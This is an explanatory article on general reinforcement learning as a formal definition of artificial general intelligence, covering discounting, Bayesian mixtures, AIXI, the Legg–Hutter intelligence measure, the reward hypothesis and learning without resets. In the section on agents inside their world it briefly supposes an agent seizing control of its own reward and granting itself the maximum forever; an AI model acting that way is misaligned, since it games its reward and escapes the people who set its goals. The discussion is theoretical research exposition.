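# Artificial general intelligence as general reinforcement learning in a single environment that cannot be reset

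## What is general reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. The agent may be a program, a robot or an animal, and the reward is a number it receives after every action that measures how well things are going. Most researchers keep the problem manageable by assuming a lot about the agent's world. General reinforcement learning, sometimes called universal reinforcement learning, makes almost none of those assumptions. What happens next may depend on anything that has happened since the beginning, the agent may see only part of the world, and some mistakes may be permanent. Many theorists regard this problem as the formal statement of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could learn any task a person can.

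Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a survey of the field, ask what behaviour would be optimal assuming as little as possible about the environment. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this general problem stays hard even with unlimited computation, because the agent does not know the rules of its world and has to discover them while it is already acting. In chess the rules are known, so an agent with unlimited computation could play perfectly by searching the game tree to the end.

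### The loop of action and percept

Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent chooses an action aₜ. It then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, and step t+1 begins. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward could come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

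The history at step t is the sequence of actions and percepts before that step, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁. A policy is a function that takes any possible history and returns the next action, or a probability for each available action. It therefore specifies in advance how the agent would act throughout its lifetime, including after histories that will never occur. This definition already covers learning, since an agent that learns is one whose policy returns different actions as the history grows. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accordingly treats "agent" and "policy" as synonyms.

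An environment, much like a policy, is a function. It takes a history and the action just chosen, and returns a probability for each possible next percept. The percept may depend on everything earlier but not on future actions. For instance, the reward for a winning chess position may depend on how the player arrived there. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) gives this example and describes history-based environments as arguably the most general class. Once the policy and the environment are fixed, the probability of any finite history is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each percept.

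Leike adds the technical conditions that the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. A more substantial idealisation, which theorists call dualism, is that the agent stands outside its environment and the two affect each other only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a program playing Go, but often false of a machine in the physical world, whose hardware is part of the environment it acts on. Leike concedes that the theory of agents embedded in their worlds is underdeveloped.

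The agent interacts with one environment, once, producing a single history that starts at step 1. Nothing outside the loop ever resets the environment by returning it to its starting state so that the agent can try again. The theory often uses averages over possible histories to calculate what might happen, but the agent experiences only one of them.

### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

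A sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, which would leave no way to compare two policies that both earn something for ever. The usual remedy is a discount function. It attaches a weight γₜ to the reward of each step t, with no weight negative and with a finite total. The weight that remains from step t onward is

Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …

and Leike uses it to define the value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h that has reached step t:

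V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) × E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over all possible futures, given the history h, when the agent follows π in environment ν. Value is expected discounted future reward, rescaled.

Dividing by Γₜ, the total remaining weight, makes value measure how good the agent's prospects are from the current step onward, however many steps have passed. Under the most common discount function, the geometric one, each step's weight is a fixed fraction of the weight before it. If that fraction is 0.99, the remaining weight at step 1 is 99, so an agent that will earn the maximum reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 99. At step 1,001, the same future rewards add up to only about 0.004. Dividing by Γₜ gives a value of 1 in both cases, and it always keeps value between 0 and 1. The optimal value is the highest value that any policy could reach from a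 given history, and an optimal policy attains it after every history. Under the conditions on rewards, actions, percepts and discounting given so far, every environment has at least one optimal policy.

Discounting also determines how far ahead an agent has to look. The effective horizon for a tolerance ε is the smallest number of steps H after which at most a fraction ε of the discount weight from time t onward is left, or Γₜ₊ₕ/Γₜ ≤ ε (the subscript h stands for H). With geometric discounting, this ratio is the discount factor raised to the power H. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 1%, the effective horizon is 459 steps, because 1.002% of the weight is left after 458 steps and 0.992% after 459. An agent that ignored everything beyond those 459 steps would misjudge the value of any policy by at most 0.01.

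With geometric discounting, this number is the same at every age. If the weight of step t is instead 1/t², the 1% horizon is roughly 99 times the agent's age, so at step 100 it reaches about 9,900 steps ahead. If every step up to some final step counts equally and nothing counts afterwards, the horizon shrinks as the end approaches. In all three cases, the weight on a given step's reward is the same no matter when the agent considers it. Leike calls such discounting time consistent.

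### What the textbook setting provides

Textbooks begin with a much simpler kind of environment, the finite Markov decision process (MDP). *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes an environment with a finite list of states. The agent sees which state it is in, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on that state and the action just taken. One finite table therefore describes the environment completely. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot that collects empty cans in an office has two states, battery high and battery low. Searching brings in more cans than waiting does, but it drains the battery. If the battery runs flat, someone rescues the robot and recharges it, and the robot receives a reward of −3.

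Many textbook tasks also come in episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. An episode ends in a terminal state, a reset follows, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. Sutton and Barto cover continuing tasks too, which go on without limit, so the lack of episodes does not by itself separate general reinforcement learning from the textbook. The recycling robot could run forever without a reset, and its worst mistake would still lose it only 3 units of reward and interrupt its work, because the rules of its environment provide for a rescue.

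*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) simplifies the general case to an MDP in two steps. The first assumes that the observations come from a state of the world, perhaps hidden from the agent, and that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. This gives a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The second assumes that the observation reveals the state, which gives an MDP. If the number of states may be infinite, the first step excludes no environments, because the "state" can be the whole history. The textbook setting is restrictive because it requires the states to be few and visible.

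Leike lists four assumptions typical in the literature: full observability, a finite number of states, ergodicity and computability. General reinforcement learning drops the first three, each of which would remove a particular difficulty for the agent.

In a fully observable environment, an agent would not need memory, because its current percept would contain everything relevant to choosing an action. A shopper in a supermarket, by contrast, has to remember what is missing at home because the kitchen is out of view. Most video games for the Atari 2600, a console that researchers have long used as a test bed, are close to fully observable, since the four most recent frames together usually contain everything a player needs to know.

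If there were finitely many states, the agent would also encounter some of them repeatedly. Learning algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting every state many times, so that the agent can compare what followed each action. Repetition becomes scarce even when the number of states is finite but large. The Atari console's 128 bytes of memory allow 256¹²⁸ states, a 309-digit number, although the vast majority never arise in play. When the state is the whole history, no state can occur twice, because every step makes the history longer. The agent can then apply what it learned at one moment to another only by relying on its assumptions about how environments work.

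General reinforcement learning does not assume that the environment is ergodic. In an ergodic environment, the agent eventually reaches every state from every other, whatever it does, so it can recover from any mistake. Leike contrasts an Atari player, who can restart the same game after losing, with a robot that drives off a cliff and cannot start again.

### Candidate environments and the Bayesian mixture

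An agent that knows its environment faces a planning problem, which is to work out the optimal policy and follow it. In general reinforcement learning, the agent knows only an environment class, the set of environments it treats as possible. Leike states the problem as choosing, given a class of environments, a policy that maximises expected reward when interacting with any environment in the class. This statement is deliberately vague. A policy that earns more reward in one environment may earn less in another, and the problem doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other. The agent gets experience only from the one real environment, and it must act before it knows which member of the class that is.

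The usual treatment assumes that the real environment is somewhere in the class. Theorists call this the realizable case. They also take the class to be countable, meaning that one could write its members in a list, possibly an endless one. The agent starts with a prior, a positive weight w(ν) for each candidate ν, and the weights add up to 1. Each weight is the agent's degree of belief that ν is the real environment. The Bayesian mixture, written ξ, is the weighted average of what the candidates predict. For a possible next percept e,

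ξ(e) = sum over all candidates ν of w(ν) × ν(e)

where ν(e) is the probability that candidate ν gives to e, after the history so far and the action just taken. When the percept arrives, the agent revises every weight by Bayes' rule:

new w(ν) = w(ν) × ν(e) / ξ(e)

A candidate gains weight if it assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. The mixture is also a function from histories and actions to probabilities of percepts, so it is an environment, and an agent can plan in it as it would in any other.

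Aslanides and colleagues ran agents of this kind in a small maze of square tiles, where a dispenser pays out rewards at random. The agent can sense the walls next to it, but a tile with a dispenser looks the same as an empty one, so the agent can find the dispenser only by standing on tiles and seeing whether they pay out. Suppose the maze has just three tiles in a row, one of which has a dispenser that pays a coin with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. There are then three candidate environments, one for each possible location of the dispenser. The agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on the dispenser being on the left tile and 0.25 on each of the other two.

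The agent stands on the left tile and receives no coin. The probability of this is 0.25 if the dispenser is there and 1 if it is elsewhere. The probability of no coin under the mixture is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.625. The weight on "left" falls to 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.2, and each of the other two rises to 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4. The agent tries the left tile again and receives no coin, then moves to the middle tile and receives one.

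| What has happened so far | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| No coin on the left tile | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No coin on the left tile again | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A coin on the middle tile | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two failures made "left" less credible without ruling it out, since an unlucky run is always possible. The coin left only one candidate, because it had probability zero under the other two. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, compares this to Karl Popper's picture of science, in which observations refute conjectures, and notes that the Bayesian rule includes refutation as its extreme case. Every starting weight must be positive, because a candidate with weight zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. What an agent learns also depends on what it does. In the table, "middle" and "right" kept equal weights as long as the agent stayed on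 the left.

The same example shows what happens when the true environment is missing from the class. Suppose there is no dispenser. The weights still add up to 1 after every step, and the agent can only shift its belief from tile to tile when no coins come. Or suppose there are two dispensers, one on the middle tile and one on the left. After the coin in the middle, the agent is certain of "middle", so the mixture gives probability zero to a coin on the left. If the agent later returns to the left and receives a coin there, the updating rule divides by zero, and the new weights are undefined.

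A larger class of environments is more likely to include the true one, but classes grow quickly. Aslanides and colleagues count 2³⁶ candidates, about 70 billion, for a six-by-six maze with only two kinds of tile. One of the models they use instead gives the agent the layout and leaves only the dispenser's location uncertain. Theorists who ignore limits on computation can admit every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This class is infinite but countable, because each program is a finite string of symbols. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the best-known agent of this kind, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which plans using a mixture of all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

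The Bayesian set-up assumes that the true environment lies in the class. Aslanides calls this the set-up's only strong assumption, whereas Leike calls it rather weak, provided the class is large enough. The size of the class accounts for most of the difference. For three tiles in a row, the assumption is strong. For all computable environments, Leike has a reasonable case, because the class covers most if not all problems that AI researchers study, current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and no evidence suggests that the physical universe is not. However, no program can compute AIXI's own behaviour exactly, so a world that contained a second AIXI would fall outside the class.

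## Why is general reinforcement learning identified with AGI?

Reinforcement learning is the study of one way of learning, so treating it as a theory of general intelligence requires an argument. The usual argument starts from a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. If the goals are expressed as reward and the environments are all the computable ones, the result is general reinforcement learning.

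People who identify general reinforcement learning with AGI may mean that it is the problem an AGI has to solve, so any machine that solved it would be generally intelligent, however it was built. Or they may mean that people will build AGI by reinforcement learning, with a machine acquiring its abilities through trial and error in pursuit of reward. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because a machine that had learned everything it knew from books might still earn more reward across unknown environments than any other.

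### From goals to reward

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Many older definitions name a particular ability, such as abstract thinking. Under this definition, abstract thinking counts to the extent that it helps an agent achieve its goals.

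The definition requires the agent to have a goal. An agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and make no practical difference. The agent must also learn what its goal is, so Legg and Hutter guide it with rewards, as animal trainers do. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require a command of language that even a clever dog lacks. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but in a broader sense it is whatever the environment rewards, which could be winning a game or solving a puzzle. A complete description of an environment therefore also describes a task, and a wide range of environments provides a wide range of goals.

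Legg and Hutter compare Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to show why the range of environments matters. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. The class of environments should therefore be as large as possible. It cannot sensibly include every probability distribution, because most have no finite description and offer the agent little structure to learn. Legg and Hutter settle on the computable distributions as the largest reasonable class.

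This definition is based only on behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, apparently without any intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care how an agent works if it succeeds in a huge range of environments, and that understanding and consciousness are relevant only if they affect performance. The definition is a reasonable place to start for anyone who wants to know what a machine could do, but anyone who thinks that intelligence requires understanding will reject it, along with any theorem about AGI that depends on it.

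### The Legg–Hutter measure

The class contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally in a total score. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of it on a fixed universal computer, an idealised machine that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

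The universal intelligence of a policy π is then

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ, starting from the first step. Legg and Hutter need no discount function because they admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment ten bits more complex than another has 1/1,024 of its weight.

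They justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth number, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple regularities will do well in the environments that carry the most weight.

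An agent scores higher on the measure if it has familiar abilities such as memory and planning, although the definition doesn't mention them. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A simple program scores higher if it keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide or climb it. Resting earns a sixteenth of the reward that sliding down would earn at the same step, and climbing earns none. A program that considers only the next reward will keep resting, apart from the occasional random action, whereas one that looks two steps ahead will climb. Memory helps in other environments, so an agent that could both remember and plan would do better in more environments overall and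 score higher.

A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does not guarantee success in any particular environment. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn. The player receives the note for saying yes and nothing for saying no. After twelve rounds any sensible player has learned to say yes, but in round 13 the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player too dim to see the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, because it is the best choice given what the player knows. An agent that dies in some environments can therefore still score well if its weighted average is high. The measure also starts the agent afresh in every environment, although a real agent lives only once, in a single environment.

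The weighting is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper on decisions with missing data, supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong test for systems meant to be useful in ours. Restricting the class of worlds would require further assumptions about our own. An agent's score can also change with the universal computer used to define the weights, and this greatly affects what "optimal" means.

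### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

Hutter proposed the ideal agent, AIXI, before the measure. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he argued that the problem of AI had "not yet been well defined", because it is hard even to state precisely what tasks such as driving a car or surviving in nature require. He proposed AIXI to define the problem. It combines decision theory, which gives the best action when the environment's probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict when they are unknown.

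Solomonoff's prior assigns a probability to every string of symbols, using a universal computer whose program is chosen bit by bit with a fair coin. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines the prior probability of a string x as the chance that the computer's output begins with x. A program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the prior probability of x is the sum of these weights over all programs whose output begins with x. Strings that a short program can produce are therefore likely. To predict the next symbol, one compares the probability of x followed by 0 with that of x followed by 1. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, the expected total squared error of these predictions is finite, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

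AIXI applies this to an agent. The programs now read the agent's actions and respond with percepts, so each is a possible environment. The weight of a complete sequence of percepts, given the actions, is

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = sum of 2^(−length of q) over all programs q that respond to a₁…aₘ with e₁…eₘ

where m is the last step the agent takes into account. Write max{a} for the largest value over all possible actions a, and Σ{e} for the sum over all possible percepts e. At step t, AIXI chooses

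aₜ = argmax{aₜ} Σ{eₜ} max{aₜ₊₁} Σ{eₜ₊₁} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

where argmax means the action that achieves the maximum.

The formula is easiest to follow from the right. The factor ξ is the total weight of all programs that agree with the real history so far and with one imagined future. The bracket holds the reward the agent would collect in that future. The maxima and sums then work backwards from step m, averaging over what the agent might perceive at each step and picking the best action. They alternate because the agent will know each percept before it chooses the next action. AIXI carries out only the first action of this plan, observes the result and calculates again. The programs are all deterministic, so an environment that flips coins corresponds to a large collection of programs, each with different outcomes written into it.

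A small example shows how AIXI weighs learning against collecting reward. Suppose that only two programs fit the history so far, one of 100 bits and one of 103. The shorter has eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. At each step, AIXI can press a button or leave it alone. Leaving it alone gives a reward of 0.2 under both programs. Pressing it gives 0 if the shorter program is right and 1 if the longer one is. With one step left, the expected reward from pressing is 1/9, or about 0.11, so AIXI leaves the button alone. With ten steps left, AIXI can press once to learn which program is right and then act on the result. If the longer program is right, it keeps pressing and receives a total of 10. If the shorter one is right, it receives 0 for the first press and 0.2 for each of the nine remaining steps, a total of 1.8. The expected total is about 2.71, compared with 2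 for never pressing, so AIXI presses.

AIXI did not need a separate instruction to explore. It explores when it expects the information to gain it more reward than exploring loses. Its choice also depends on how much reward a mistake would lose. If a reward of 0 meant that every later reward would also be 0, pressing the button would be worth only 1.11, and AIXI would never press it.

No policy has a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI. This supports AIXI less than it may appear to, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. Whether AIXI is the ideal intelligence depends on whether the measure captures intelligence.

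*From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers including Legg and Hutter, uses the Legg–Hutter measure as a scale. It places AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies well above that, beyond what large groups of human experts can do together. AIXI is the upper limit, which real systems can only approach. Nobody has calculated a human's Legg–Hutter score, and the report does not apply the measure literally. The report takes its scale and upper limit from general reinforcement learning but defines AGI by comparison with people.

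### Can reward express every goal?

The argument for treating general reinforcement learning as the problem of AGI depends on the assumption that goals can be expressed as reward. Sutton called this the reward hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives.

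The reward hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a way of behaving. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that the reward can then be +1 whenever the agent takes the desired action and −1 otherwise. The hypothesis becomes a substantial claim if a goal is a set of preferences about what happens. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, under four assumptions about what the hypothesis means, the simple kind of reward function found in textbooks can represent such preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

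Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- The agent can compare any two prospects.
- Its preferences do not run in circles.
- Its preference between two prospects stays the same when a lottery mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that its probability, however small, outweighs everything else.

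The fifth axiom concerns time. It requires that when the same first step precedes two different futures, the strength of the agent's preference between them changes only by a discount factor. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* reaches a similar result. Without such an axiom, adding up rewards may not be enough to represent the agent's preferences, and the agent may need a second signal that multiplies the rewards.

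The fifth axiom rules out some ordinary goals, such as keeping a running total within a range, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) discusses. Someone who wants between one and three cups of coffee a day values the first cup but not the fourth, so the value of a cup depends on how many came before it. This is a problem for a reward that depends only on the current situation, but rewards in general reinforcement learning may depend on the whole history. In a life of known length, the environment could give a single reward at the last step, based on the whole history. Any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms can be expressed this way. The fifth axiom therefore limits textbook reward functions much more than the general problem.

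The first four axioms are harder to avoid. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) starts from the fact that adding any positive real number to itself enough times will exceed any other real number. The rewards in some tasks lack this property. For example, no amount of tidying should justify a hospital robot risking a patient's life. If all the tidying it could ever do is worth 1 and a death is worth −1,000,000, the robot would accept any added risk of death below one in a million in exchange for that tidying. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it. Alexander argues that an AGI should be able to take on such tasks, and concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to AGI.

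That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. Hospitals regularly accept tiny risks for the sake of routine work, so a large finite penalty may describe their priorities better than an absolute rule. Alexander also describes two changes to reinforcement learning that would remove the obstacle. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related criticism that some goals cannot be compared with each other at all, which a single number cannot represent. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) also objects to relying on a single number. General reinforcement learning thus covers a very large family of goals but not all of them, and a machine could have a perfect Legg–Hutter score without ever facing a task outside that family.

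### An agent inside its world

AIXI shares the dualism of the basic reinforcement learning framework, which treats the agent as separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is defined on the assumption that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, and that no real machine is protected in this way.

The boundary between agent and environment is hard to draw even when the agent is a person. Alexander notes in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* that some reinforcement learning researchers count an agent's body as part of its environment. The brain is part of the body, so it is unclear what remains to be the agent. If several people share one world, a single-agent framework can treat only one of them as the agent. Alexander compares the framework to Newtonian physics, which describes the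 world well enough for many purposes without being literally true.

Legg and Hutter faced the same difficulty when they asked where reward comes from. The universe contains no reward for particular agents, and humans produce their own feelings of pleasure and pain. But if an agent had complete control over its reward, it could give itself the maximum forever, and the framework would become meaningless. They suggest a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For convenience, they treat this system as part of the environment.

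Two recent proposals treat the agent as part of its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter introduced joint AIXI, which uses the universal prior to predict its own actions and percepts as one interleaved sequence. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found both positive and negative results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also has agents predict actions and percepts together, and lets them consider that other agents may work the same way they do. It solves the grain-of-truth problem, which requires that an agent's environment class contain the real environment even when equally powerful agents live in it. AIXI fails this requirement in a world that contains a second AIXI.

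These researchers have changed the formal problem in response to the objection, but they haven't given up on universal agents. The objection is still a reason not to treat AIXI as the finished definition of AGI. For an agent with a single life, the destruction or alteration of its own machinery is among the most important things that could go wrong, and AIXI can represent it only indirectly, as a change in its observations and rewards.

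### Does it matter that AIXI is incomputable?

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out what every other program will do. Hutter constructed a computable version, AIXItl, that outperforms every other agent limited to programs of length l and computing time t. Its computing time grows in proportion to t × 2^l, and 2^l is a 302-digit number when l is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

An ideal can be useful even if nobody can build it. *From AGI to ASI* compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately show how to build a modern engine. The Legg–Hutter score is also incomputable, but Legg and Hutter describe how to estimate it by running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments. They would replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also accounts for a program's running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg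 and Veness, 2011) develops an approximation for practical use.

A deeper worry is that the definition ignores efficiency. Much of what people admire in intelligence is the ability to find a good answer with limited time and memory, which AIXI never has to do. Legg and Hutter exclude efficiency on purpose because they want to measure how well an agent performs regardless of the resources it uses. That choice is defensible when defining the goal, but it leaves most of the work of building a real machine still to be done. *From AGI to ASI* concedes that Universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

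### Reinforcement learning as the way to build AGI

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of the claim about method. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. Silver and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward must eventually acquire any ability its environment repeatedly demands. In the human world, those abilities would include perception, language and social intelligence. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, for instance, would have to recognise dirt and would benefit from understanding its owners. They therefore conjecture that sufficiently powerful agents of this kind could lead to AGI.

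The argument depends on the agent being "sufficiently powerful". It shows that an agent able to learn whatever increases its reward would learn a great deal, but it does not show that anyone can build such an agent, or how much experience the agent would need. It also assumes that the agent can keep improving. An agent that destroyed itself or its surroundings while learning would never acquire the abilities it still lacked.

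Alexander replies with an ability that Silver and colleagues did not consider, designing reinforcement learning agents. Humans can do this, so an AGI should be able to as well, and some environment would have to reward it. Alexander adds that no list of examples can complete the proof. After showing that agents can learn chess, one must show that they can design agents that learn chess, then agents that design those designers, and so on without end. *From AGI to ASI* reports that AI has begun to automate AI research, which makes the ability look more attainable than it did but does not show that reward alone would produce it.

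Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, relate the claim to current technology. They argue that data from humans will run out, and that imitating humans cannot produce discoveries that humans have not made. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and further imitation would not have corrected it. They conclude that future agents should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, in a single stream of experience that continues for years. A health assistant might follow a person's sleep and activity for months and learn which advice worked. Its reward would come from measured consequences, such as a lower resting heart rate, rather than from an expert's opinion of the advice. Users could steer the agent by stating goals and giving feedback, which a neural network would turn into a reward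 function.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. This is good evidence that a system can learn from experience to go beyond its human examples, but weaker evidence about long streams of experience in the real world, because a failed proof does no lasting harm and the system can always try again.

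The strongest general systems of 2026 learned first by predicting text, which is the most obvious evidence against the claim about method. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that language models achieved broad generality, whereas earlier reinforcement learning agents mastered games and simulators but never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. Starting from human text also did not confine the later systems to what humans already knew. *From AGI to ASI* lists among current AI's achievements a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them with computer-checked proofs.

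This record is compatible with the claim that general reinforcement learning states the problem, because that claim is not about how a machine should learn. The record may even fit AIXI fairly well. AIXI consists of a universal predictor and a planner, and *From AGI to ASI* suggests that training a large model to predict enormous amounts of text can be seen as a rough approximation of the predictor. Adding search and planning would then approximate the planner. The report calls these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. It also points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so to compare it fairly with a trained language model, one would first have to give it the same training data.

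The evidence so far is more damaging to the claim about method. Today's leading approach adds some reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned to predict. Its success supports the view that reinforcement learning is useful, and perhaps necessary, for building general systems, but nobody has yet shown that an agent can become generally intelligent by pursuing reward without first absorbing human knowledge.

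Ineffable Intelligence is one of two companies now pursuing AI that learns from experience. Silver founded it in London after leaving Google DeepMind, and it aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Four of the six cofounders who joined later that year had worked with Silver at Google DeepMind.

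Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that the company aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Oak Lab's first research post describes a method for learning from a stream of data one step at a time, without storing or replaying any of it. In the company's tests, the method picked out the signals that helped with prediction, while the standard training method also learned noise. The method is only one component of a learning system and is far from a general agent.

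## What does an agent lose when it cannot be reset?

A reset returns the environment to its starting state but leaves the agent's memory intact. A robot learning to close a door needs someone to reopen the door after each success, and the robot keeps what it has learned for the next attempt. Most research on reinforcement learning assumes this help is available. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds or minutes of operation. In general reinforcement learning, the agent starts once and nobody intervenes afterward.

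### What resets provide

Resets limit how much reward an agent can lose through a failure. As Leike observes, an Atari player that can restart after every loss has little reason to be careful. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and no reward exceeds 1, even the worst decision loses at most 1,000. Without resets, a robot may lose all the reward it would have earned in years of service through a single mistake. Reflexes and upbringing keep people from making many fatal mistakes, such as stepping into traffic, but the reinforcement learning algorithms Leike described in 2016 learned that a state was bad only by visiting it.

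Resets also let an agent repeat an experiment. It can run one policy from the starting state a hundred times, average the results, and do the same with another policy. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, give this as the reason a reset action would be useful. Without one, an agent that switches policies must start the new policy where the old one left off. If the old policy drained its battery, the new one will look worse than it is. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) adds that an agent with few resets gets much less direct feedback on its performance, because it rarely sees how well it would do from the starting state.

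Theorists lose the same fair comparison when they evaluate a learning algorithm against an ideal policy. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) points out that in episodic problems, the algorithm and the ideal policy begin each episode in the same state. Without episodes, they may spend all their time in different parts of the environment.

Finally, resets make it easy to separate training from use. Developers can let an agent fail thousands of times and then judge only the finished policy. Sharma and colleagues contrast this with judging an agent on its whole lifetime. For a cleaning robot, the first approach measures how well the trained robot cleans a messy home, and the second measures how clean the home stayed, even while the robot was learning.

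An agent's reward during training can differ greatly from how well its final policy performs. In a simulated door-closing task, a standard algorithm with very infrequent resets earned an average reward of 0.37 per step during training, out of a possible 1, but its final policy scored 0 when tested on closing an open door. The algorithm had an incentive to reach the rewarded position and stay there, so it learned little about getting there again. Another algorithm, which practised undoing the task as well as doing it, earned slightly less during training, 0.33, but its final policy scored a perfect 1.

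If only the finished policy matters, resets during training are almost entirely beneficial. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes experiments in which the agent returned to the start with a fixed probability at every training step. The agent learned faster, and the optimal policy stayed the same because the resets affected only which experiences the agent learned from. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise treats resets as part of development, when operators routinely replace worn robot parts and clear the workspace, whereas the finished controller has to work without resets.

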